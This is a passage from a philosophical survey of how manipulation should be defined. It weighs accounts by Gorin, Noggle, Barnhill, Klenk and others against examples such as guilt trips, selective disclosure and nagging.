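For the patient, this could depend on how her doctor introduces the new treatment, say an injection. If he calls it a third approach, she may follow the ratio rule and lower her confidence in the operation from 0.6 to 0.3. If he calls it another drug, she may see her choice as between surgery at 0.6 and drugs at 0.4, and divide the 0.4 between the tablets and the injection. Both descriptions are true, so a doctor who wanted her to have the operation could mention the injection, as honesty requires, and still choose the description less likely to lower her confidence in the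 operation.

A lie can also change a person's beliefs exactly as the ratio rule requires. If the doctor invents a third treatment to sell the patient vitamins, she may move to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 just as she would for a real one. So the rule can't distinguish honest additions to her options from dishonest ones, even if it is a good rule for rational belief.

### Leaving a mistaken picture in place

People can also have a possibility in mind but be sure it is ruled out. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, uses a mathematical model to work out how a persuader should deal with such an audience. In his example, a lawyer wants the largest possible award for her client, and a judge wants the award to match the damage. The damage could be nothing, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, and the lawyer knows the respective probabilities are 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge is convinced that the damage is either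 nothing, with probability 0.7, or $2,000, with probability 0.3.

The lawyer designs an investigation and has to disclose whatever it finds. The judge holds on to his view of the case as long as the evidence is consistent with it. If the evidence rules out both of his possibilities, he gives up that view and adopts the lawyer's starting probabilities. Galperti finds that the lawyer does best with an investigation that has four possible results:

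| What the evidence leaves open | Probability | What the judge concludes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.2 | No damage | $0 |
| No damage or $2,000 | 0.3 | Each is equally likely | $2,000 |
| $1,000 or, very rarely, $2,000 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 or $3,000 | 0.2 | Each is equally likely | $3,000 |

In the model, when the judge thinks two amounts are equally likely, he awards the larger. The probabilities in the table are approximate because the lawyer can make the rare case as rare as she likes. The average award is about $1,800, although the average damage is $1,000.

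In the third row, the evidence nearly always means that the damage is $1,000, and the lawyer has disclosed all of it. But the judge has ruled out $1,000, so he takes the same evidence as proof of $2,000. Galperti calls this hiding, and contrasts it with the surprise in the last row, where the lawyer makes the judge accept that he was wrong about what was possible. If she always hid the amounts he had ruled out, the average award would be $1,600, and if she never hid them it would be $1,500. She does best by correcting his view of what is possible only when that raises the award.

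Galperti uses "persuasion" in the economist's broad sense and doesn't say whether any of this is manipulation. Many people would find a lawyer who designed her investigation this way manipulative, especially in the third row's case. If she is, she manipulates the judge by relying on a mistaken view he already had of what is possible. A definition that requires a *change* in what someone thinks possible would not cover this. It would cover only the surprise, in which she at least gets him to see that the damage could be $1,000 or $3,000.

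The judge's beliefs are about what happened, not about what he can do, since he could award any sum he liked. But they determine which awards he considers, and in similar cases the beliefs are about the options themselves. A patient might arrive convinced that her condition always requires surgery. A doctor who wants to operate can answer her questions about the operation truthfully and in detail, without having to tell her that there are no tablets.

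### "There is no alternative"

The most direct way to change someone's beliefs about her options is to tell her that she has only one. If a manager tells his staff that the firm will close next week unless they accept a pay cut, and this is true, he has given them important information. If he has turned down a loan that would keep the firm open and tells them there is no alternative, he is deceiving them, and most people would also say that he is manipulating them.

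Often, people who say there is "no alternative" mean that they don't like the alternatives. The manager may have considered the loan and thought the interest too high. But his staff may take him to mean that a loan isn't possible, and they are less likely to argue with that than with his opinion that the loan is a bad idea. He has presented his own preference as a fact about their options, and he may half believe it.

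A manipulator can get a similar result without saying anything false. In an example of Gorin's, David and Jack are both interested in Susan. Jack is a committed Catholic who prefers to date other Catholics. Susan is Catholic too, but Jack doesn't know this, and David doesn't want him to find out. David recently saw Susan going into a synagogue to meet the rabbi about a charity fundraiser. He mentions to Jack that he saw her there, hoping Jack will conclude that she is Jewish and so not a possible partner for him. Gorin counts this as both manipulative and deceptive.

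It isn't obvious which of Jack's options has changed. He can still ask Susan out, and he knows it. We might say that she is no longer among the options he considers, that he now thinks he has lost the option of dating a Catholic called Susan, or that he has the same options as before and likes one of them less. These all describe the same change in Jack, so it would be odd if our choice of description determined whether David manipulated him.

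The change would also be the same if Susan really were Jewish and David had mentioned it in passing. Jack would lose interest for the same reason, and David would still be pleased. We might think David a little sly if he mentioned it to put Jack off, but he would have told Jack something true that Jack would want to know.

Many manipulators don't change what options their target thinks she has. Gorin quotes an example from Carol Rovane in which you are about to go out without your umbrella, and someone decides it would be amusing to make you take it. She knows you always take yours when your housemates take theirs, so she removes all the other umbrellas from the stand. You notice they are gone, infer that your housemates expect rain, and take your umbrella. You knew all along that you could take it or leave it, and she changed only which you preferred. Cheney's flattery didn't change what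 Bush thought he could do either.

The proposal therefore counts some persuasion as manipulation and misses some manipulation. Telling someone about a new treatment or a closed road is persuasion that changes what she thinks she can do, and manipulators often change only what people want. Lying about anything that matters to a person's choice can be manipulation, and the proposal is plausible because lying about her options is such a clear case.

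Defining manipulation as making a person's view of her options *less accurate* would cover the tablets in the cupboard and the loan that the manager turned down, but it would also cover the pharmacist with the old catalogue. It would also leave out influence that adds a real option to someone's list. Suppose Tonya's partner rings late in the evening, when he knows she is loneliest, and tells her that her key still works and she could be home in twenty minutes. Her sister rings a little later to say that the spare room is free. Both truthfully tell Tonya about somewhere she can go. If only her partner is manipulating her, the difference can't lie in the accuracy of what she believes about her options.

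## Does manipulation work by going round reason or by staying hidden?

When Tonya's partner rings late in the evening, he may be relying on her loneliness to sway her where no argument could. He may also be relying on her not to notice why he chose that hour. The two most familiar process definitions reflect these possibilities. One defines manipulation as influence that goes round or interferes with a person's reason, and the other as influence the person doesn't see.

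In 1974, Lawrence Stern defined manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. Cohen, who quotes Stern, thinks this is the most popular account of what makes manipulation distinctive. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) also treats it as the dominant view, but argues that it is false.

Gorin uses "rational capacities" to mean a person's abilities to revise her beliefs logically, judge her options by her own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on her judgement of what she has most reason to do. An influence bypasses these capacities if it doesn't engage them at all, and subverts them if it engages them but stops them from working properly.

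### Bypassing reason

The clearest case would be subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes you buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such techniques almost certainly work far less well than people suppose. If they did work, though, few people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

The philosopher Eric Cave describes a more ordinary possibility, which he calls "motive manipulation". It works through motives that move a person unconsciously, rather than through her concerns, which she is conscious of. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go with a companion to the opening of a play. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers her unconscious compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the opening. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

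Most manipulation doesn't bypass reason. When Janice's father guilt-trips her about going on holiday, she knows that her parents will worry, weighs this against the holiday and decides to cancel. Gorin describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. He needs his listeners to reason, because they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

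We could loosen the definition so that an influence bypasses reason whenever it works by something other than reasons. This would cover the guilt trip, but it would also cover smiling at a clerk or wearing a good suit to an interview. Cohen argues that it might even count all speech as manipulation, because speakers rely on delivery to convey what they mean, and delivery is not a reason. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical way of telling someone that he can't do it, and the listener has to tell which from the delivery.

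A defender could reply that working out what a speaker means from her tone is a use of reason. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the smile, which is meant to put the clerk in a good mood and not to tell him anything. Bypassing reason is therefore at most one way of manipulating people, and probably an uncommon one.

### Subverting reason

Gorin considers several readings of "subvert". The narrowest is that the manipulator puts the target in a state of mind in which they can't reason properly. Cave's theatregoer does this, and so do officials who frighten the public before introducing a bill that will increase the officials' power. Frightened citizens tend to give too much weight to anything that promises safety.

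But a manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. Gorin imagines a Dr Rasmussin, whose patient Ms Jackson is ninety and unlikely to live more than six months. She demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that doesn't threaten her life. He doesn't intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by calling it futile. So he truthfully tells her how many patients don't survive the treatment, rather than how many do, and she decides that it is too risky.

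To cover this case, Gorin considers a broader reading, on which an influence subverts someone's reason if it keeps her reason from serving the aims and values she already has. Ms Jackson thinks nothing that might extend her life is futile, so by her own values she should have gone on insisting. However, the same trick can serve a person's values. A doctor might use it on a severely depressed patient to get her to make the decision she would make on reflection but can't face while ill. Gorin counts this as manipulation, though not as wrong, so the broader reading misses it. It also misses the case of Jacques, who reasoned correctly from his own beliefs when his cousin James argued him out of his faith and so into suicide.

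Perhaps reason has the larger job of guiding us towards what we really have reason to do, whether or not we recognise it. On this reading James does subvert Jacques's reason, because he exploits Jacques's mistaken belief that God's absence would be a good reason to die. Claudia Mills similarly says that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, because they care whether a reason will work and not whether it is sound. Gorin agrees about what manipulators care about, but he thinks it undermines the rest of her view, because they will therefore use good reasons whenever those work best.

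### Manipulating someone with good reasons

In Gorin's main example, someone plans to tell you a lie in two months' time. Call him your neighbour. The lie is so outrageous that you may not believe it, so he sets out to win your trust. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, tells you truths that you can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin's argument runs roughly as follows:

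1. If you read your neighbour's diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you for those two months.
2. During that time he fully engaged your reason. He didn't disturb it or exploit any flaw in it.
3. His advice led you to true beliefs and good decisions. You even had good reason to trust him, since he was never going to get the chance to tell the lie.
4. So he manipulated you without bypassing or subverting your reason, even on the broadest reading.

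One could deny the first step and say that your neighbour was only preparing to manipulate you. Gorin would answer that the neighbour had already manipulated you into trusting him. The third step is more doubtful. Your neighbour's good advice presumably led you to believe, mistakenly, that he was honest. Someone who intends to deceive you is untrustworthy even if circumstances stop him.

Gorin's other example has a similar weakness. A presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming, but she can't win on that issue. She finds out from pollsters which other policies are popular, adopts them, argues for them well and wins. Then she pushes through emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them. But they didn't realise how much their votes would also affect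 emissions policy, and she had arranged her campaign to keep them from realising it.

If these replies succeed, they support only the broadest reading of "subvert", on which manipulation leads people to get something wrong. That is very different from going round reason, since your neighbour relied on your reasoning at every step. An honest neighbour could have given you the same advice with the same effect on your choices, and the only differences would be that your neighbour had a plan and you didn't know about it.

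### Hidden influence

Perhaps, then, manipulation depends on the target's ignorance, as in Alan Ware's definition. In 2005 Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. By this they mean influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

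Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum support this with two examples in which you love martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, your friends parade fine martinis in front of you until you give in. In the second, other friends know that you worry about your weight, and they plot to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink. The three writers think that only the second group manipulates you, although it leads you to the better decision. You could see what the first group was doing, and could weigh it or resist it like any other temptation, but you didn't know that the second group was influencing your decision.

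This definition has advantages over Stern's. It doesn't count the interview suit as manipulation, because interviewers know that applicants dress up and can allow for it. It also explains why people who discover they've been manipulated often say they feel like puppets.

The view that manipulation must be hidden has trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. A boy whose friends jeer at him until he smokes knows what they are doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call this coercion if he can't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if he can.

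Neither description seems to fit. An influence can be irresistible without being coercive. Cohen imagines a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers a stranger a million dollars for his shoes, and a gang member who threatens to beat the stranger up for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, but only the threat is coercion. And a parent who buys the phone after a teenager's twentieth request needn't have accepted a bad argument, because the teenager may not have offered one.

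Hidden influence can also be innocent. Suppose a patient is a little deaf and embarrassed about it. Her doctor speaks more slowly when he compares the two treatments, and takes care that she doesn't notice. This helps her follow the comparison, which leads her to choose the tablets. He has influenced her decision in a way he meant to hide, but he hasn't manipulated her.

Strudler's version avoids this result, because the slow speech would have worked just as well if she had noticed it. It still covers Ms Jackson, who would probably have kept demanding her treatment if she had realised how the doctor's choice of figure was affecting her. Strudler offered his description only as a sufficient condition, and that modest claim seems to be the part of the hidden-influence view most worth keeping.

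### Hidden intentions

People can notice an influence without knowing its purpose. Smokers can see why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. But suppose, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do, that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there to turn smokers into drinkers. The pictures and their effect on smokers would be just as obvious, but the public could rightly feel manipulated.

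Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This explains what was wrong with your neighbour's good advice, since he pretended to be a friend with no ulterior motive. It also covers the employee who flatters her boss while pretending to do so only because she admires him.

Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, requires slightly less. In his definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator thinks that person wants or intends, using methods that obscure the manipulator's own intentions and make them deniable. One of his examples is a lobbying organisation that prints its leaflets to look like utility bills so that people will give them more attention.

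Some guilt trips work better because the person using them can deny their aim. Janice's father can say that he wasn't trying to stop her from going and only wanted her to know how worried they were. But a teenager who nags for a phone and the friends who jeer at the boy to get him to smoke are open about what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that tactics like these need plausible deniability to work or to count as manipulation.

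Keeping an intention to oneself isn't enough for manipulation either. In one of Cohen's examples, a man hopes to win over a friend of Dina's. When Dina runs into him and asks whether she should go to a party, he truthfully tells her that some of the people there would be useful for her to meet. He doesn't tell her that he hopes she will bring her friend. Cohen doesn't think he manipulates her. In a second version, the man knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he seeks her out to tell her about the same people, with the same private hope. Cohen thinks that he does manipulate her in this case.

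Bělohrad could reply that the man merely keeps quiet about his motive when Dina asks for advice, whereas he gives her a false impression of it when he seeks her out. This is a good reply, and it fits Cohen's remark that we have no general duty to tell other people what we are after. It doesn't account for the nagging teenager, though, who applies pressure openly. Deception about intentions may explain how people can manipulate with good reasons, but it can't be common to all manipulation unless we stop counting open pressure as manipulation. Defining manipulation by such deception also shifts the focus from how the influence works on the target to what the influencer has in mind.

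### Leaving out the other side

A persuader can be sincere about his conclusion and still hide something about how he argues for it. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and her arguments are honest and relevant. She also knows facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

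Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It requires the persuader to believe that her conclusion is true and justified, and to hold back true evidence because she fears it will mislead the other person. The other person must also have no compelling reason to expect her to hold it back. Jurors know there are rules about what lawyers may tell them, and customers know that a salesman will dwell on the strengths of his product, so neither the lawyer nor the salesman is a rational manipulator. A persuader also isn't a rational manipulator if she leaves out a point because she has run out of time or because the other person already knows it.

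Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob hasn't agreed to a discussion in which she selects the evidence for him, and she couldn't tell him what she was doing without spoiling the effect. She also takes over a judgement that was his to make. The belief he ends up with is fragile, because he may later come across the facts she left out. If he does, he may also stop trusting her.

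This is a better example of manipulation by sound argument than Gorin's, because Anna has no plot to deceive Bob later and wants him to believe what she believes. She hasn't bypassed his reason. Whether she has subverted it depends on whether she is right that the facts she left out would have misled him. If she is right, leaving them out helped him reach the truth. Her case best fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since her silence works only if Bob doesn't know about it.

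One could still doubt that "manipulation" is the right word. Breakey defends it partly with dictionary definitions, including "to manage or utilize skillfully", which would apply to any good teacher. His condition about expectations also means that the same silence can be manipulative in one conversation and not in another. He discusses doctors as an unclear case. A patient may expect her doctor to stick to medical science, but she may also expect the doctor to raise anything she would find relevant, because he needs her informed consent. He might show her sound evidence for an operation but leave out a rare complication that he thinks would frighten her unduly. Whether he manipulates her then depends on which expectation she is entitled to have, and we couldn't discover that by studying how the evidence affected her.

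### Making an option feel good or bad

The philosopher Alexander Fischer argues that manipulation need not be hidden or defeat a person's reason. In his account, a manipulator intentionally influences someone's feelings, emotions or moods by presenting an end, such as an action or a product, as pleasant or unpleasant. This makes the person more or less likely to choose it, but leaves them free, at least in a minimal sense, to refuse.

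Fischer's examples of manipulation include open and even benevolent influence. A lonely grandmother mentions in a pitiful voice how long it has been since you called, and you look for a free weekend even though you can tell what she is doing. Legend has it that Frederick the Great overcame Prussian suspicion of the potato partly by posting soldiers round a potato field, so that people would think the crop valuable. Fischer also discusses Rudinow's case of a woman who tries to seduce her husband so that he will miss his poker game. When he accuses her of manipulating him, she cheerfully admits it.

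The account easily covers nagging and peer pressure, which make refusal unpleasant but not impossible. Fischer also explains well why people think of manipulation as sly and harmful. He says that deception can make manipulation more effective and that selfish people often use it, but that manipulation requires neither deception nor selfishness.

Fischer's account is so broad that it seems to include a friend who makes her evening at the greyhound track sound like fun and hopes you will come along next time. He could accept this, because he thinks manipulation is a neutral tool and often harmless. But then we would need another word for what people complain about when they say that someone has manipulated them. The account also seems to leave out the false statistic if it changes the patient's estimate of her chances without playing on her feelings, and it leaves out Anna, who gives Bob only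 arguments. Fischer does explain how pressure can move people who see it coming, which the hidden-influence view does not.

### Can an appeal to emotion be part of good reasoning?

Both Fischer's account and the looser versions of Stern's formula contrast influencing someone's emotions with giving her reasons. But Fischer warns against making the contrast too sharp, since emotions help us see what matters and act on it. Fear, for example, is a rational response to a dangerous animal.

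Some appeals to emotion seem to improve people's reasoning. A smoker may know the death rates without having taken in that they apply to him. A gruesome picture may lead him to give the risk the weight it deserves, even if it contains no new information. When we ask a child how she would feel if someone took her toys, we appeal to her feelings more than to any fact she has overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such appeals are inherently manipulative.

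We could therefore accept that rational persuasion can include appeals to emotion. The picture and the question about the toys would then not count as manipulation, but we wouldn't know whether the officials who frighten the public into accepting their bill are manipulating people. As the encyclopedia points out, we would still have to decide which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and that is close to the question we began with.

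Barnhill's two stories about Janice illustrate the problem. In both, her father openly plays on her guilt, and she thinks about what he says before she gives in. The obvious difference is that in one story she ought to feel guilty about stealing, while in the other she has done nothing wrong by booking a trip to Brazil.

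## Does manipulation work by inducing mistakes, or by indifference to reasons?

Barnhill thinks Janice's father manipulates her over the trip to Brazil but not over the embezzlement, because of what he thinks of her guilt in each case. He believes she ought to feel guilty about the embezzlement. But his real objection to the trip is the expense, and if he makes her feel terrible about worrying her parents, he is causing guilt that he himself considers excessive.

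Barnhill builds on Noggle's 1996 paper, which presents an influential version of the trickery account of manipulation. On this account, a manipulator aims to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

### Beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle pictures a manipulator adjusting three psychological levers. In his view, each lever has an ideal setting, and someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers further from those settings.

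Beliefs should be true, and people making a decision should attend to the beliefs that bear on it. A manipulator can lie or hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Barnhill describes a member of Congress who fills a speech about a spending bill with acronyms that nobody outside government knows. The member then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes.

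A person's desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Noggle retells a story in which the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. If the students really conditioned him, he wanted to move towards the door without believing he had any reason to.

Emotions should suit the situation. Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. It would be reasonable for Peter to feel sad, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her. Emotions should also draw our attention to what matters. While Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with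 the holidays.

Noggle doesn't think any technique is manipulative in itself. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what he has reason to do is practising therapy. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that you give their suffering the weight she thinks it deserves is engaging in moral persuasion. Noggle calls such cases "non-rational counselling". For him, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer intends to move the person's beliefs, desires or emotions toward or away from what the influencer considers ideal.

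This makes the trickery account less of a process definition than it appears. The students and the psychologist could use the same method and differ only in the states they aim to produce. A faulty desire is an outcome, although Noggle requires only that the manipulator intend it, so he can count Satan's failed temptation of Christ as manipulative. The faulty desire is also distinct from the final choice. Irving wants Tonya to choose well, but if he tries to bring that about through guilt he thinks she has no reason to feel, Noggle can still call this manipulative.

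### Whose ideals count?

People disagree about when anger is appropriate and which facts are relevant. Noggle could have defined manipulation by the correct ideals, by the target's own, or by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. He chooses the influencer's view, partly because lying also depends on what the speaker believes. A lie is still a lie if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Noggle also thinks it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and an influencer can know what he thinks is appropriate even if he doesn't know what really is.

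This choice means that, on Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively, because he thinks the fears are justified. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the sincere racist might be even worse than someone who only pretends to be racist in order to manipulate. He also says that a child who sulks because she honestly thinks her wishes matter more than other people's isn't acting manipulatively. When Gillian Brock suggested to him that a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion is a counterexample, he replied that the advertiser's sincerity is what makes him non-manipulative.

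Jason Hanna, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, would use the correct ideals instead. On his view, the racist manipulates his audience. But this view has trouble with honest mistakes. Suppose a friend mishears a conversation and tells you about an insult that nobody uttered, meaning to make you angry. Your anger is objectively inappropriate, yet she seems to have misinformed you rather than manipulated you.

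The comparison with lying is convincing as a way to judge the influencer, but it is less helpful for understanding what has happened to the target. Suppose two campaigners hand out the same frightening leaflet and only one of them believes it. It makes sense to call only the insincere one manipulative. But the leaflet affects its readers in the same way whoever hands it to them, so it would be odd if only those who met the insincere campaigner had a complaint about its effect on their minds. According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill suggests that our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

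### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. She imagines that George W. Bush is unsure about some harsh policies, including the invasion of Iraq. His adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. Rove knows that this is a terrible reason to invade a country, and that Bush ought to feel more guilt and compassion than he does. By Noggle's standard Rove is acting manipulatively, but to Barnhill he seems to be just giving advice.

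Barnhill suggests that the difference has to do with self-interest, since Rove gets Bush to fall short of an ideal in a way that serves Bush's interests. But she can't simply say that manipulation goes against the target's interests. In another of her cases, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulates him, even though the medicine is good for him.

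Her solution is to look at what is *typically* good for a person. It typically isn't in your interest to let flirting settle medical questions, even if it works out well this time. She also considers what is likely to be bad for the person in the present context. Suppose Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent, a graduate of Princeton. He stirs up Bush's rivalry with Princeton graduates so that Bush will show it in a debate and lose votes. Barnhill supposes that a cold, controlled rivalry usually serves Bush well. But it won't serve him in this debate, so on her account Rove is manipulating him.

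Under the resulting definition, a manipulator intentionally and directly influences another person's beliefs, desires or emotions, making her fall short of the manipulator's ideals in a way that typically isn't in her interest or isn't likely to be in this context. The word "directly" excludes a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her more agreeable. Barnhill also thinks simple lies and intimidation aren't manipulation, but admits she has no clever way to exclude them.

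The clause about self-interest excludes Rove's advice, but it also seems to exclude some cases of manipulation. Suppose a woman spends months inflaming her brother's greed, resentment and envy until he agrees to cheat their sister out of an inheritance. She knows his greed is excessive, and it makes him rich. If increasing someone's self-interest typically benefits him, Barnhill would have to say that the woman hasn't manipulated her brother, which is hard to believe. Perhaps Rove's remark looks like advice simply because he tells Bush something true and lets him decide what to do about it.

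The clause also adds another outcome to the definition. To apply it, we need to know what kind of faulty state the influencer has caused and how such states usually affect people's lives.

### Nagging and other pressure

The trickery account has trouble with the teenager who nags for a phone. She needn't say anything false, and it isn't obvious that she is trying to give her parent an inappropriate desire or emotion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes two similar cases. Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. Taylor hates drinking but lives in a cheap fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily, and he feels he must join in to keep his place.

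Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as a kind of pressure. Rational persuasion puts no pressure on people and coercion puts a great deal on them, so manipulation could be any amount of pressure in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, say that an influencer becomes manipulative when he stops trying to convince someone in good faith and tries to "engineer" her agreement by putting pressure on what he takes to be the manipulable features of her motivation. If the incentives are so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist them, he is coercing her.

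This account fits the teenager but not Iago, who misleads Othello without pressing him to do anything. As the encyclopedia notes, most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. Even this claim may be too strong. If a friend tells you truthfully that she will be very hurt if you miss her wedding, she makes it harder for you to stay away, but she is hardly manipulating you.

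Joel Rudinow tried to cover both trickery and pressure in 1978. He started with the idea that you attempt to manipulate someone if you try to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if you direct it at a weakness that you suppose will leave her unable to resist, so his definition had two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It covers the wife who seduces her husband before his poker game, because she is counting on his giving in to desire. The friend with the wedding isn't a counterexample unless she is relying on your inability to bear anyone's disappointment.

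But Rudinow doesn't explain what deceiving someone has in common with playing on her weakness, or why we use one word for both. According to the encyclopedia, we should accept that there are two unrelated kinds of manipulation only after a proper search for something they share. Barnhill suggests a shared feature when she restates her definition in terms of weaknesses, in which she includes gullibility as well as vanity and tender-heartedness. An influencer can also create a weakness. People's readiness to make sense of information quickly usually serves them well, but it becomes a weakness when a politician overwhelms them with acronyms and then offers one simple chart.

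### Is giving in a mistake?

Noggle has since proposed a different common feature, which is that all manipulators try to get people to make mistakes. Adopting a false belief is a mistake, and so is acting akratically, meaning against your own judgement of what is best. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. The parent, for example, thinks she shouldn't buy the phone but buys it anyway to get some peace. Noggle's 2025 book develops this into what he calls the Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that manipulation operates by inducing a mistake.

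The Mistake Account also distinguishes manipulation from coercion. Valerie makes no mistake when she hands Cody her purse, because keeping it would be foolish. The parent, by contrast, may well regret the phone the next morning.

Cohen has criticised the claim that pressure works through weakness of will, and the encyclopedia says it remains to be seen whether the claim will prove convincing. Some cases seem to count against it. If Carola believes that Mark will hurt himself, eating a bad lunch is plainly her best option, and she can eat it without weakness of will. Taylor may have worked out that the low rent is worth a few unpleasant evenings. In the example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, the patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with her doctor may need his goodwill more than she minds the drug. Even the parent might decide that a quiet month is worth the price of a cheap phone.

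A defender of the Mistake Account could say that these people aren't victims of manipulation. If the pressure makes giving in the sensible choice, it is mild coercion or an unpleasant offer. This reply is consistent but awkward. Two teenagers could nag in exactly the same way, and only one would have manipulated her parent, because the other's parent had calmly decided that the phone was worth buying.

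The defender could reply that both teenagers were *trying* to get their parents to make a mistake. But this doesn't seem true of most people who nag. A teenager who wants a phone probably thinks her parents ought to buy it. Even if she doesn't, she probably has no preference about whether they change their minds or give in against their better judgement. She wants the phone, and will keep nagging as long as that seems likely to get it.

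### Reasons as levers

This suggests a different kind of definition, based on how the influencer treats reasons. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones and treats reasons only as means of influencing people. Noggle thinks her account nearly matches his when the target is a belief, but he objects that it leaves out manipulators who change someone's desires or emotions without offering any reasons, as Skinner's students did.

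The neighbour who gave you good advice to win your trust is a problem for Mills's account, because the reasons he gave you weren't bad. Gorin still defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude to reasons, but doesn't require the reasons to be bad. In 2018 he defined it as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

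Gorin illustrates tracking with the example of Carlos, who has had a worrying performance review. At the office party, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it was, but he would have said the same if he had thought it incompetent, because he only wants her to like him. Like a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, his praise is accurate but would have been the same whatever the facts were.

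On this view, Lucinda needn't make any mistake about her own work. She may be mistaken about why Carlos is praising her, but Gorin's definition doesn't mention that mistake or any other faulty state. It is therefore closer to a pure process definition than the trickery account is.

It isn't clear, though, which reasons the influence has to track. Gorin might mean the target's reasons for doing what the influencer wants. Klenk considers a view of this kind, on which you manipulate someone if you don't care whether the change you want is reasonable for her. He objects that ordinary honest influence would often count as manipulation on this view. A marketer who puts up an honest poster about the benefits of a new medicine may not care about the aims of everyone who walks past it, but he isn't manipulating them.

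### Does the method reveal reasons?

Klenk therefore looks at how the influencer chooses his method. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he says that an influencer aims to manipulate someone if and only if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

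A manipulator can care about the result, and even about the target's welfare. Parents often care a great deal about whether their small children have good reasons to put on a coat, but still choose whatever method gets the coat on. Klenk says these parents manipulate their children, but suspects that this is often permissible.

Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar wants you to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. On Klenk's account, a manipulator similarly doesn't care whether his method helps you see your reasons. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but changed the word to "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" too often made people think of lazy manipulators. Iago, for example, plans carefully but doesn't care whether anything he says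 gives Othello a real reason.

Klenk's account easily covers nagging. It also covers a politician who doesn't care about the environment but learns that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. She doesn't aim to give them false beliefs about the environment or inappropriate concern for it. A defender of the trickery account could say that the voters break a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated.

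But indifference is very common, and much of it seems harmless. A mother tells her daughter that the stove is hot and will burn her. She wants the child to keep away and would have been just as happy with any words that worked, whether or not they explained anything. Her warning seems to be manipulation under Klenk's second condition, even though it gives the child an excellent reason in plain language.

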